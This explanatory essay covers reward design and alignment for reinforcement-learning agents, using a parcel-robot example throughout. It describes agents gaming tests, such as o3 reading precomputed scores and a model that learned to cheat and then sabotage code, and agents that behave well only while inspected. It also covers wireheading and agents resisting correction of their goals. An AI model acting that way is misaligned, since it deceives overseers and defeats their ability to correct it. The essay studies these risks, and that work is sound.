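The joy drive shows why writing a reward function is hard. A programmer can connect a hunger drive to a battery gauge, but no instrument measures joy. Any knowledge the agent has of other people's feelings is in its learned representation, which doesn't exist when the programmer writes the code. The programmer could install a ready-made smile detector, but then the cost would be low whenever the detector saw smiles, including smiles on a screen. Hard-wiring also makes mistakes permanent. Silver and Sutton's network can at least change when somebody complains, while the learning process can't tamper with LeCun's drives or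 improve them.

One reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for the layered world model.) The reply's author also sees the exercise as useful practice in finding faults in such proposals, even if nobody builds the system.

LeCun has said that alignment will be manageable and less difficult than many people claim, though he considers the question speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have also argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Byrnes can agree, since the agents he describes seek power only because it helps them get something else. LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines is a stronger argument. Engineers made jet engines safe by building them, watching them fail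 and improving them. AI developers can do the same only if they notice the failures.

### Punishing the collisions that somebody notices

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Such a reward can penalize a lie only if something in the world reveals it, so in practice it penalizes the agent for getting caught.

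The parcel robot's penalty of 20 worked because the designers detected every collision. If they instead detected a collision with probability $p$, the direct route would have an expected score of $8-20p$, while the detour would still score 5. The detour would score higher only if $p$ were above 0.15.

A better planner also considers more routes:

| Plan | Steps | Chance that someone notices a collision | Score |
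|---|---|---|---|
| Main street, hitting someone | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Detour, hitting nobody | 5 | none to notice | 5 |
| Alley without cameras, hitting someone | 3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Covering the sensor, then main street, hitting someone | 3 | 0 | 7 |

A robot that knows only the first two plans takes the detour, which makes its behavior look considerate. If it can also generate the plan that goes through the alley, it chooses that plan under the same reward.

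The designers could raise the penalty. With a penalty of $K$, the main street beats the detour whenever $p$ is below $3/K$. A penalty of 300 therefore deters the robot from the main street unless the chance of detection is under 1%, and it lowers the alley's score to −8. But covering the sensor still scores 7, however large the penalty.

Training can unintentionally teach the robot to distinguish watched collisions from unwatched ones. After a noticed collision, training lowers the reward predictor's estimate for what the robot just did, but an unnoticed collision brings no penalty, so the estimate goes back up. If the robot's latent state registers whether a camera is in view, the estimates for watched and unwatched collisions diverge. False alarms make this worse by penalizing the robot for appearing to have collided with something when it hasn't.

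If the designers catch every collision during training, the reward fits "don't hit people" and "don't get caught" equally well. Byrnes argues that a powerful agent would eventually settle on "don't get caught". That is a prediction about learning, and it does not follow from the equal fit alone.

Developers can test for the problem by setting traps, situations in which an agent wrongly believes that nobody is watching. Byrnes recommends this, but only as a sanity check. To learn whether an AI would copy itself onto the internet, developers have to make it believe that it can, and a very capable AI may recognize the trap. He puts more hope in rewards that respond to the agent's thoughts, which could in principle punish a lie that nobody has discovered.

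### Training, watching and correcting

Developers normally deal with specification gaming by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and train again. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent that was supposed to race its boat drove in circles to collect points instead. Designers can reward such an agent for passing waypoints, or remove the targets it was circling to collect. Byrnes calls this trial-and-error approach great for today's agents.

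He expects it to fail once an agent can plan around it. Suppose the agent has a goal its developers don't share, and its world model includes the developers and how they respond when they see something wrong. The agent can then predict that they would retrain it and plan around this as it would any other obstacle. For example, it may behave well until they stop checking.

The parcel robot can illustrate when behaving well only during inspections would earn more reward. Suppose it makes one delivery a day and earns 7 for covering the sensor or 5 for taking the detour. The developers inspect it for the first 10 days. If it covers the sensor on the first day, they retrain it to take the detour every day after that, and its total over $N$ days, measured by its current reward function, is $7+5(N-1)$. If it waits until the inspections end before covering the sensor, its total is $10\times5+7(N-10)$.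 Over 100 days, waiting earns 680 and covering the sensor immediately earns 502. The totals are equal at 11 days, so a robot that plans less than 11 days ahead covers the sensor while the developers are still inspecting it.

Short planning horizons therefore offer some protection. A group at DeepMind has studied a training method called MONA that uses them to stop an agent from carrying out long strategies that its overseers don't understand. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue long-term goals and find strategies no human would think of, and Huang and Lin, Silver's investors, also advertise "non-human strategies". Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that long-term goals are probably necessary for human-level AI, but he regards this as bad news.

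The robot also needs some way to learn that misbehavior leads to retraining. A language model can learn this from text, but an agent that learns only from experience would have to observe it. If developers restart that agent from scratch after every failure, it might never get the chance. Silver and Sutton's agent would have many chances, because its reward changes repeatedly over a single long lifetime and it can learn what causes the changes.

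Byrnes expects profits and demonstrations to keep improving until the cycle fails, when agents would change rather sharply from useful to extremely dangerous. An agent's first attempts to hide something might be clumsy. He fears that developers would correct whatever they caught, stop seeing problems, and congratulate themselves. But those attempts would also give researchers examples to study, and nobody knows how long that stage would last.

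One commenter on his essay thought the timing mattered most. If the cycle fails early, companies will have to invest in something better. If it fails late, AI may already have helped solve alignment. The dangerous case is a cycle that lasts long enough for AI to automate capabilities research but not safety research.

### Whether companies will have to solve it anyway

A company loses money if its AI writes code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Another commenter argued that specification gaming would therefore hold back capability until somebody solved it. He imagined a million AIs doing research and producing papers that looked good but were wrong. A company that wanted real research from them would have to learn how to specify what it wanted, and could then use that knowledge to specify good conduct too.

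Byrnes replied that a company needs only a reward button and patience. It could give an AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if the account reached $1 billion, after waiting a further year to check for lawbreaking. The company could judge the result without knowing how to achieve it, just as customers can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The AI would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes thinks it must be able to do this before it reaches human level.

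He compared the arrangement to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then controlling the supply. He thinks it would work for making money until the AI could seize the button or coerce the person who pressed it. It would not work for alignment research, because experts disagree about which arguments in that field are sound, and the AI would learn to produce convincing ones.

The commenter objected that waiting for people to check results would lose most of the value of automation, and that an AI able to earn a billion dollars unsupervised would find loopholes in the instructions. He said he would become much more optimistic if such an AI could seize the button and went a year without doing so. Byrnes agreed that this would be a reason for optimism, but he was worried about an AI that held back only because it could not yet succeed.

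Later experience fits neither view very well. In spring 2025, Byrnes described the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as a minor problem that the companies would correct very soon without new ideas. That June, METR, an organization that tests frontier models, reported that when o3 was asked to speed up a program, it found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that. METR was still finding cheating by frontier models in 2026, so commercial pressure had not produced a quick fix. But the models became far more capable in the meantime, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that specification gaming would hold capability back.

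The objection is strongest for failures that customers notice. Companies have strong reasons to fix those, and may learn something general from doing so. They have much less reason to fix a failure that makes the product appear to perform better and hurts someone who isn't a customer.

### How well experts write rewards

Reinforcement learning specialists mostly design rewards by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 specialists, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, write a reward function for the hungry and thirsty animal from Singh's experiments.

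The task was to keep the animal free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behavior when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So eleven people had written a reward that would pass a test in the easy layout and fail in the harder one.

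One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under these rewards, the animal's best policy is to drink forever. Standing at the water earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 per step. The rewards look sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each condition is. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged conditions one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

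The researchers also tested 5,196 rewards on a single learning algorithm with different discount factors. The ranking of the rewards at $\gamma=0.99$ was almost uncorrelated with their ranking at $\gamma=0.8$ (a correlation of 0.07). One reward kept the animal free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.8, but for about 13,000 at 0.99. Singh's point that the best reward depends on the agent therefore applies even when only the discount factor changes.

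The task involved one small grid and an hour's work, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how a professional team would do with months to work. The task was also unusually easy in one way, because the participants knew exactly what they wanted and could count it.

The same habits appear in research on self-driving cars, where mistakes are more serious. Booth and colleagues report that all the publications in a survey by Knox and others of reinforcement learning for driving used rewards designed by trial and error. Knox's team also ran sanity checks on published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check calculates how high the crash rate can be before an agent would do better to stay at home. On the main street, the parcel robot earns 8 for a clean delivery and −12 for one with a collision. If staying at home scores 0, the robot will set out as long as it hits someone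 on fewer than 40% of its trips. Few people would choose a collision penalty of 20 after seeing that figure, even though it sounds severe next to a reward of 10.

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that some goals cannot be written as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the parcel robot passes two junctions and may keep left or right at each. The designers don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it chooses the same one at both, so that pedestrians can predict it. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first junction, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the rewards at the second. Then $L_1+L_2$ and $R_1+R_2$ would both have to be larger than $L_1+R_2$ and $R_1+L_2$. That is impossible, because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two.

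Designers can get round this by including the robot's earlier choice in its state. The result is still relevant to a reward for good conduct, since keeping a promise also depends on what happened earlier, but detecting a lie is a much harder problem.

### Treating the reward as evidence

If experts so often write the wrong reward, an agent might do better not to take it literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. The agent treats the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true one, $r^*$:

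$$P(r^*\mid\tilde r)\;\propto\;P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

$P(r^*)$ is the prior probability the agent assigns to $r^*$ being the true reward. $P(\tilde r\mid r^*)$ is the probability that a designer whose true goal is $r^*$ would write $\tilde r$, given the environment she had in mind.

Suppose the parcel robot's designers wrote its reward for an empty warehouse and never mentioned collisions. They would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about pedestrians, so the robot cannot infer from the omission whether they did. When it meets someone in the street, it might consider collision penalties of 0 and 20 equally likely. The direct route then averages 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot takes the detour. In the original experiment, an agent avoided lava that was absent from the environment its reward was written for.

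Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for this approach, because it assumes that designers will write rewards that fail only in a new layout. The approach still requires a sensible list of possible rewards and a way to recognize that a pedestrian is something new. A robot that was equally cautious around everything unfamiliar would complete few deliveries.

Assistance games extend the idea to the whole relationship between a person and an agent. The two share one reward function, but only the person knows it, and the agent has to infer it from what she says and does. This answers one of Byrnes's objections to Silver and Sutton, because the person's approval is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself. An agent that forced her to approve would learn nothing and gain nothing.

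The agent also has a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks a shortcut through a garden is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the owner. Going ahead is worth −5 on average, and staying out is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it takes the shortcut only when doing so is worth 10, so asking is worth 5 on average. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking is still worth 3.5.

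That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Once it is 99% sure that she welcomes the shortcut, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking is worth about 8.9, so it stops asking. This is fine if the robot is right, but its confidence may come from a faulty model of how her behavior reveals her wishes, in which case it will ignore her objections when it shouldn't. Ryan Carey made a similar criticism in 2018. Instead of writing a reward for good conduct, the designers have to write or train a sufficiently accurate model of human behavior.

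For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, which helps a player build houses in Minecraft without being told the design, even though there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. It extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the player's actions and the hidden reward, then uses those predictions to plan. In a study with human players, people needed fewer actions when the assistant helped them. This shows that the method can scale far beyond toy problems, although in this test a misplaced block was easy to see and the player had no reason to fear the assistant.

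### Language models as authors and judges

Developers have begun to use language models to write reward functions, because the models contain a great deal of information about what people want. Nvidia's Eureka (2023) prompts a model to write several reward functions in code, trains a simulated robot on each, and returns the results to the model for another attempt. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Byrnes doubts that such methods will help with his problem, because they automate the cycle of training, watching and correcting. They would improve the search for a reward that produces visibly good behavior, but they would not detect an agent that hides its bad behavior.

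A language model can also act as the reward function and score what the agent did. This would weaken Byrnes's argument about agents that follow the literal code of a reward. Because the model understands English, the designers would not need to define "hurt" in code. They could show it the robot's camera footage and ask whether anyone got hurt.

A strong enough agent might find footage that the judge overrates. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, when developers push a language model too hard toward a high score from a learned judge, the model finds strange outputs that the judge scores too highly, such as one word repeated over and over. Those outputs are harmless, but Byrnes expects an agent that plans well to find tricks that work in the real world. DeepSeek avoided learned judges when training R1-Zero on reasoning problems, partly because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking.

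A commenter was more hopeful, since judging is often easier than doing and the judge can be as intelligent as the agent. He pointed out that spam filters work quite well. Byrnes replied that people had developed all of the commenter's examples by trial and error, against opponents whose successes became known. The judge still sees only what the cameras record, so the agent still has an incentive to act off camera.

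A long project is even harder to judge. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building up a company, basing each decision on what it learned along the way. A judge that looks at only one of those decisions cannot tell whether the decision is honest. The judge would need much of the same experience, and Byrnes suspects that acquiring it could change the judge's own goals.

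## Why an agent's goals can differ from its reward

Suppose the parcel robot's designers get its reward right, so that every collision is detected and subtracts 20 from the reward. The robot may still knock someone over, because its planner chooses routes using the reward predictor and the critic rather than the reward function itself. The robot learned both from past deliveries, and both can be wrong about a street it has never tried. Conversely, a reward may contain a serious mistake that does no harm because the agent never learns to exploit it.

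### How the critic learns

The standard method for training a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent compares what the critic expected with what it now has reason to expect, and moves the estimate part of the way:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The step takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earns it the reward $r$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

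Suppose the critic values an alley at 8 because it resembles other quick alleys, while the safe detour is worth 5. This alley is crowded, and a delivery through it ends in a collision that hurts someone, for a total reward of −12. For simplicity, treat each trip as a single step that ends the task, so $V(s')=0$, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. After the first trip, $\delta$ is −12 − 8 = −20 and the value drops to 6. After the second, it drops to 4.2, and the robot switches to the detour, having hurt two people.

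The value also stays at 4.2, far above the true −12, because the robot no longer uses the alley. An estimate that is too low can last even longer. If the critic values a footbridge at 3 when it is worth 7, the robot keeps taking the detour and never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. Engineers make agents explore for this reason, but exploring is also how the robot would find out about the alley.

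DreamerV3 and similar agents also train their critics on imagined trips, so they might lower the alley's value before anyone got hurt. But the reward $r$ on an imagined trip comes from the learned reward predictor, so this correction works only if the world model already predicts the crowd and the reward predictor already predicts the penalty.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains why a gap between an agent's goals and its reward matters more when the agent is very capable. TD learning brings the critic close to the reward in familiar situations, but a capable agent is valuable because it thinks of unfamiliar plans. If the critic overrates such a plan, the agent usually tries it, receives a disappointing reward and learns from it. But if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

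TD learning can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of being punched by a woman called Tessa, mistaking her for her identical twin, Jessa, and then being nervous around Jessa. Even a critic that is right about everything the agent has experienced can be wrong about situations it hasn't encountered, because many value functions fit the same history. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series that he revised in January 2026, points out that a function that values the reward signal itself always fits.

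### The drug that people avoid

Byrnes thinks people are the clearest examples of agents whose goals differ from their reward. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug even though taking it would trigger a strong reward in the brain. They have never had that reward, so it has not changed what they want, and they dislike the idea of becoming addicted. Some people even alter the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect.

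This looks admirable because we see it from the agent's side. A programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent that avoided the rewarded behavior and then tampered with the reward so that it could keep avoiding it. That agent's goals would be hard to predict from the code.

The example is less clear-cut than Byrnes suggests, since a value function is supposed to estimate long-run reward. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 10 today and −2 on every later day. At $\gamma=0.9$ the later days add up to −18, so even a perfect critic would give taking the drug a negative value, −8. A person's goals differ from her reward only if she refuses the drug even though it would increase her total reward over her whole lifetime. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. Most people say they would refuse to enter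 it, though what people say about an imaginary machine is fairly weak evidence.

### Turner's argument that agents do not seek reward

Alex Turner made a more general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), also using drugs as an example. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it tries everything. Under that assumption, a huge reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would spread back through the agent's value estimates until the agent set off to get some. Real agents do not explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

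Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He does not expect training to produce such an agent. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, nothing in its training pushes it to press the button, because no thought about the button has ever led to a reward. The robot may avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons and leaves the trash where it is.

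One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as putting trash in cans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim. He concludes that a reward is a tool for shaping an agent and does not express what the designers consider good. He thinks designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize and ask what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen.

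He allows that agents may want reward as a weaker, secondary goal, as some people seem to. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after each reward, without planning in a world model. In the original text he suggests that the main lessons carry over to model-based agents, but he gives much less support for this claim.

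### When a planner does seek reward

A planner chooses actions by their predicted reward. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of AlphaZero, which picks moves largely by their estimated chance of winning. One contributor argues that any model-based agent will pursue reward if it picks actions by their estimated total reward and is smart enough to estimate that total accurately. On this view, people pursue reward too, but badly, because they roughly average the few vivid consequences that they think of. When they imagine entering Nozick's experience machine, their families' grief therefore outweighs a lifetime of bliss.

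Another contributor doubts that the exception for model-free training holds, and gives an example with two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling the left one if the levers are swapped after training. But if the network has a memory and a record of its past rewards, and is trained through many swaps, it will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times after a new swap and then switch, with no further training. Model-free training has then produced a policy that adapts when the rewarded lever changes.

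An agent can follow its reward in this sense without wanting the signal for its own sake. AlphaZero cannot tamper with its reward because its world model contains only a board. But if an agent's world model includes the computer that calculates its reward, an accurate critic will give a very high value to taking over that computer, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes describes this as a Catch-22, because a critic inaccurate enough to avoid the problem has, by definition, goals that differ from the reward. He would prefer the critic to stay wrong about wireheading.

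An agent's wrong goal might stay wrong without help, because the agent judges any plan to change itself by its current values. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes imagines a villain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not try to protect it by making himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. One reader replied that people fail to avoid this kind of self-deception all the time.

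So Turner and his critics disagree less than their slogans suggest. An agent whose critic estimates value only roughly wants the things that came with reward in its past. As the critic improves, the agent comes closer to wanting whatever brings reward. More diverse training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as *Physics of RL* finds in a mathematical toy model. Turner had noticed a possible reason, which is that working out what will earn reward helps with every task, while a habit of picking up trash helps with only one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claims that the misbehavior of current AIs, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles a drive to score well in training and tests.

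### The coin at the end of the level

The idea that an agent could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward was mostly theoretical until Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

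The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, and it differs from specification gaming because the agent scores badly on its own reward. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and "go right" was probably easier to learn.

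The critic had also learned the wrong goal. On 950 images from the game, its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Training on one reward had therefore given the actor and the critic different wrong goals. This agent was model-free and had no planner, but a planner guided by that critic might well have stopped at the wall.

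In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because the reward had not distinguished between seeking the color and seeking the shape.

A third agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all, as if keys had become a goal in themselves. The same process could benefit people if an agent that learned to cooperate because cooperation earned reward kept cooperating when it no longer did.

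The CoinRun failure was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin in the new levels without reward information there, though it kept learning in those levels. All these agents were small and played one simple game. Varying the coin's position also requires someone to suspect that position is the problem, and the corresponding problem is much harder to guess for an agent that runs a company.

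### Cheating that spread

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a stranger case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments taken from Anthropic's real training. As expected, the model learned to make tests pass without solving the problem.

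The model also did things that no test had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code, including code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training to describe the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The reward stayed the same and the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior mostly did not appear. A likely explanation is that people who cheat in human writing tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like that sort of character. Cheating with permission doesn't suggest a bad character, so learning to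 do it doesn't have the same effect.

The result calls for some caution because the researchers deliberately gave the model information about cheating and chose environments where cheating was possible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehavior, so that a model behaves well in ordinary tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

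#### What this says about model-based agents

The study shows that rewarding the same cheating in the same way can produce quite different motives, but it doesn't establish that a model-based agent would generalize as the study's models did. The parcel robot was not trained on text about cheats, so it has no such character to imitate, and its designers cannot tell it in words that a trick is allowed.

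Byrnes rejects most inferences from language models to the model-based agents he discusses. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he takes training on automatically graded tasks, the kind Anthropic used, more seriously than training on human feedback, because models trained on graded tasks have often lied and cheated. But if kind chatbots are poor evidence about model-based agents, malicious ones are too, so this study gives his argument little support. The study is more informative about hybrids that start from a model trained on human text and add a world model and a planner.

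CoinRun, which does not involve text, supports the general point that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin in every version, but whether it learned to pursue the coin depended on where the coin was placed in a few levels.

### Too much sculpting or too little

If the critic's errors can either cause harm or prevent it, designers have to decide how long to keep correcting them. Byrnes calls this correction "sculpting" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), and distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as enjoying a new activity. An agent that does anything important has to keep learning about the world, but its designers could in principle stop updating its desires. Byrnes thinks this might make the agent less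 capable, but that one which relied on foresight could still be very powerful.

If the sculpting never stops, the critic comes to match the reward ever more closely, including its mistakes. Suppose the parcel robot again has the flawed reward under which covering its sensor and hitting someone earns 7, while the detour earns 5. The critic starts by valuing the trick at 2, because it resembles damage that brought penalties before. As long as the robot never tries it, the flawed reward does no harm. If exploration makes the robot try it repeatedly, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value reaches

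$$7-5\times0.9^{k}$$

after $k$ tries. It passes 5 on the ninth try, and from then on the robot covers its sensor by choice.

The designers could prevent this by freezing the critic before the robot experiments with the sensor. But if they freeze it before the robot has tried the crowded alley, the alley keeps its value of 8, and the robot hits someone there every day even though its reward is good. Byrnes describes goal misgeneralization as the result of failing to update an agent's desires, and specification gaming as the result of updating them in a way that makes them worse.

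Machine learning engineers routinely stop training early because they expect a network to learn the simple, true pattern first and the quirks of its data later. Byrnes doubts that this would give an agent the intended goal. An agent may learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", because other people's annoyance is easy to notice. In that case, stopping early would leave it with the wrong goal.

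#### Agents that stop their own sculpting

An agent may interfere with the process by which reward shapes its goals. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The same habit could help an AI preserve its goals, which would be good if its designers liked those goals but bad if they were trying to correct them. An AI might also edit its own learning rate much more easily than a person could operate on his own brain.

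Byrnes expects agents to protect their goals by default. For example, a man who has spent years on a project to prevent nuclear war would turn down a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. There are exceptions, since plenty of people are glad that their desires changed as they got older. At first, an agent is too incompetent to interfere with its training. The difficulty for designers is making sure that it wants the correction to continue by the time it can interfere.

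#### Goals that shift as the agent learns

Stopping early makes an agent's goals depend on which desires it acquired first. Those desires depend in turn on its surroundings, the design of its network and possibly even the random seed used in training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and is more worried about what happens to a goal when the agent's understanding changes.

Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing in an agent's world model, edit the critic to value it highly, and prevent later updates from lowering that value. The concept will still change as the agent learns. Likewise, an agent that wants to do what its owner wants may start with a simple picture of her. If it later discovers that her wishes contradict each other and vary with her mood, it is unclear what its goal requires. A person in a similar position would think about the new case and notice how they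 felt about it. The agent has no such reactions to consult unless its designers have built in something like human social drives.

One commenter doubted that people are so different, arguing that models like Claude already reason in detail about unusual situations, using moral intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. The commenter added that much of morality comes from culture, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that the internet is full of people's reactions to science fiction, so a strange scenario from a story is not really new to a language model. The commenter's point seems right for agents that learn from human culture, but it has little bearing on agents that learn only from their own experience.

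### What designers choose besides the reward

As Byrnes describes, the source code has a slot where programmers can put any reward function they like, but the agent may not end up wanting what that function rewards. Designers also influence its goals when they choose its environments, the order in which it encounters them, the concepts its world model can form and the point at which its desires stop changing. Two teams could therefore install the same reward function and get agents that want different things.

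The CoinRun agent kept its skill while pursuing a goal that nobody had chosen, which if anything makes it easier to believe that a capable agent can lack concern for others. But we can't infer whether an agent will care about people just from whether its reward includes their welfare, because the agent may learn a goal that differs from its reward.

Influences other than reward give designers more ways to correct an agent, and some of these take little effort. Moving the coin in one level out of fifty helped a great deal, as did rewording a prompt. However, the researchers made both changes after seeing what had gone wrong.

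## Whether understanding people leads to caring about them

Since an agent's goals can differ from its reward, it might come to care about people even if its reward has nothing to do with them. One hopeful idea is that understanding people leads to caring about them. An agent that works among people has to learn what they want and feel, and perhaps it can't understand them well while remaining indifferent to them.

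Byrnes's onlooker learns why Ahmed is queuing for ice cream but has no new wish to join him. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, however, Byrnes adds that most people would find queuing slightly more attractive after seeing Ahmed do it, especially if they admire him, because they like to fit in. Byrnes attributes this to an inborn reward and thinks people mistake it for part of understanding Ahmed.

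Learning itself could still produce concern, and Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, has described how that might happen.

### How empathy might come free

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy needs no special mechanism. He defines empathy as feeling and responding to another's emotions as if they were one's own.

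He starts from the fact that an agent experiences only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face. It has to judge the rest with a learned reward model (the reward predictor and the critic), which takes the world model's encoding of a situation as input. A world model with separate concepts of falling over for the agent and for everybody else would need up to twice the storage and twice the data. An efficient model instead encodes "I fall" and "she falls" in similar ways. Once the reward model has learned that falling is bad, it assigns both a low value, so the agent dislikes seeing her fall even though its reward function is purely selfish.

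In Millidge's account, empathy arises because real agents have to estimate values from limited experience. He does not claim that understanding people is enough to make an agent care about them. He gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the true value of any situation. AIXI would predict people's thoughts very well and use the predictions to exploit them.

Millidge predicts that empathy should be common among animals and stronger toward similar creatures. People do tend to empathize less with more distantly related species. Rats will refuse to pull a lever that gives them food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. In a brain-imaging study, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first responded with empathy to both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. These findings fit Millidge's theory, but we would also expect them if evolution had built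 in concern for relatives and allies.

He hopes that an AI trained on human writing might encode human experiences close to its own. But an AI in a data center has no body that can fall over, so its experiences may be too different. Larger models might generalize more widely or draw finer distinctions, and he isn't sure which effect would be stronger.

### How learning removes it

Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) accepts that such spillover happens but argues that it soon disappears. A child who loves tofu may feel positively about feta the first time she sees it, because the two look alike, but the feeling ends with her first bite. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the other person's hug brings the baby no reward, so learning corrects the reward model's wrong prediction. The world model cannot merge the two cases either, because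 being hugged and watching a hug have different consequences that it needs to predict.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of −10 whenever it falls over, and nothing when a person does. Its reward model adds up two learned numbers, $c$ for "somebody falls" and $s$ for "it is me":

$$\text{own fall}=c+s,\qquad \text{another's fall}=c$$

At first the robot has experienced only its own falls. The two features always occurred together, so learning has split the penalty equally between them, at −5 each. When the robot first sees a pedestrian fall, it therefore predicts −5.

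No penalty arrives, so the error is 0 − (−5) = 5. With a learning rate of 0.2, $c$ rises to −4. Then the robot falls over itself. It predicts −9 and receives −10, so both numbers drop by 0.2, to −4.2 and −5.2. If it keeps alternating between seeing a person fall and falling itself, its predictions change as follows:

| Rounds | Predicted for a person's fall | Predicted for its own fall |
|---|---|---|
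| 0 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| 1 | −4.2 | −9.4 |
| 3 | −3.2 | −9.0 |
| 4 | −2.9 | −9.0 |
| 10 | −1.7 | −9.4 |
| 20 | −0.7 | −9.7 |

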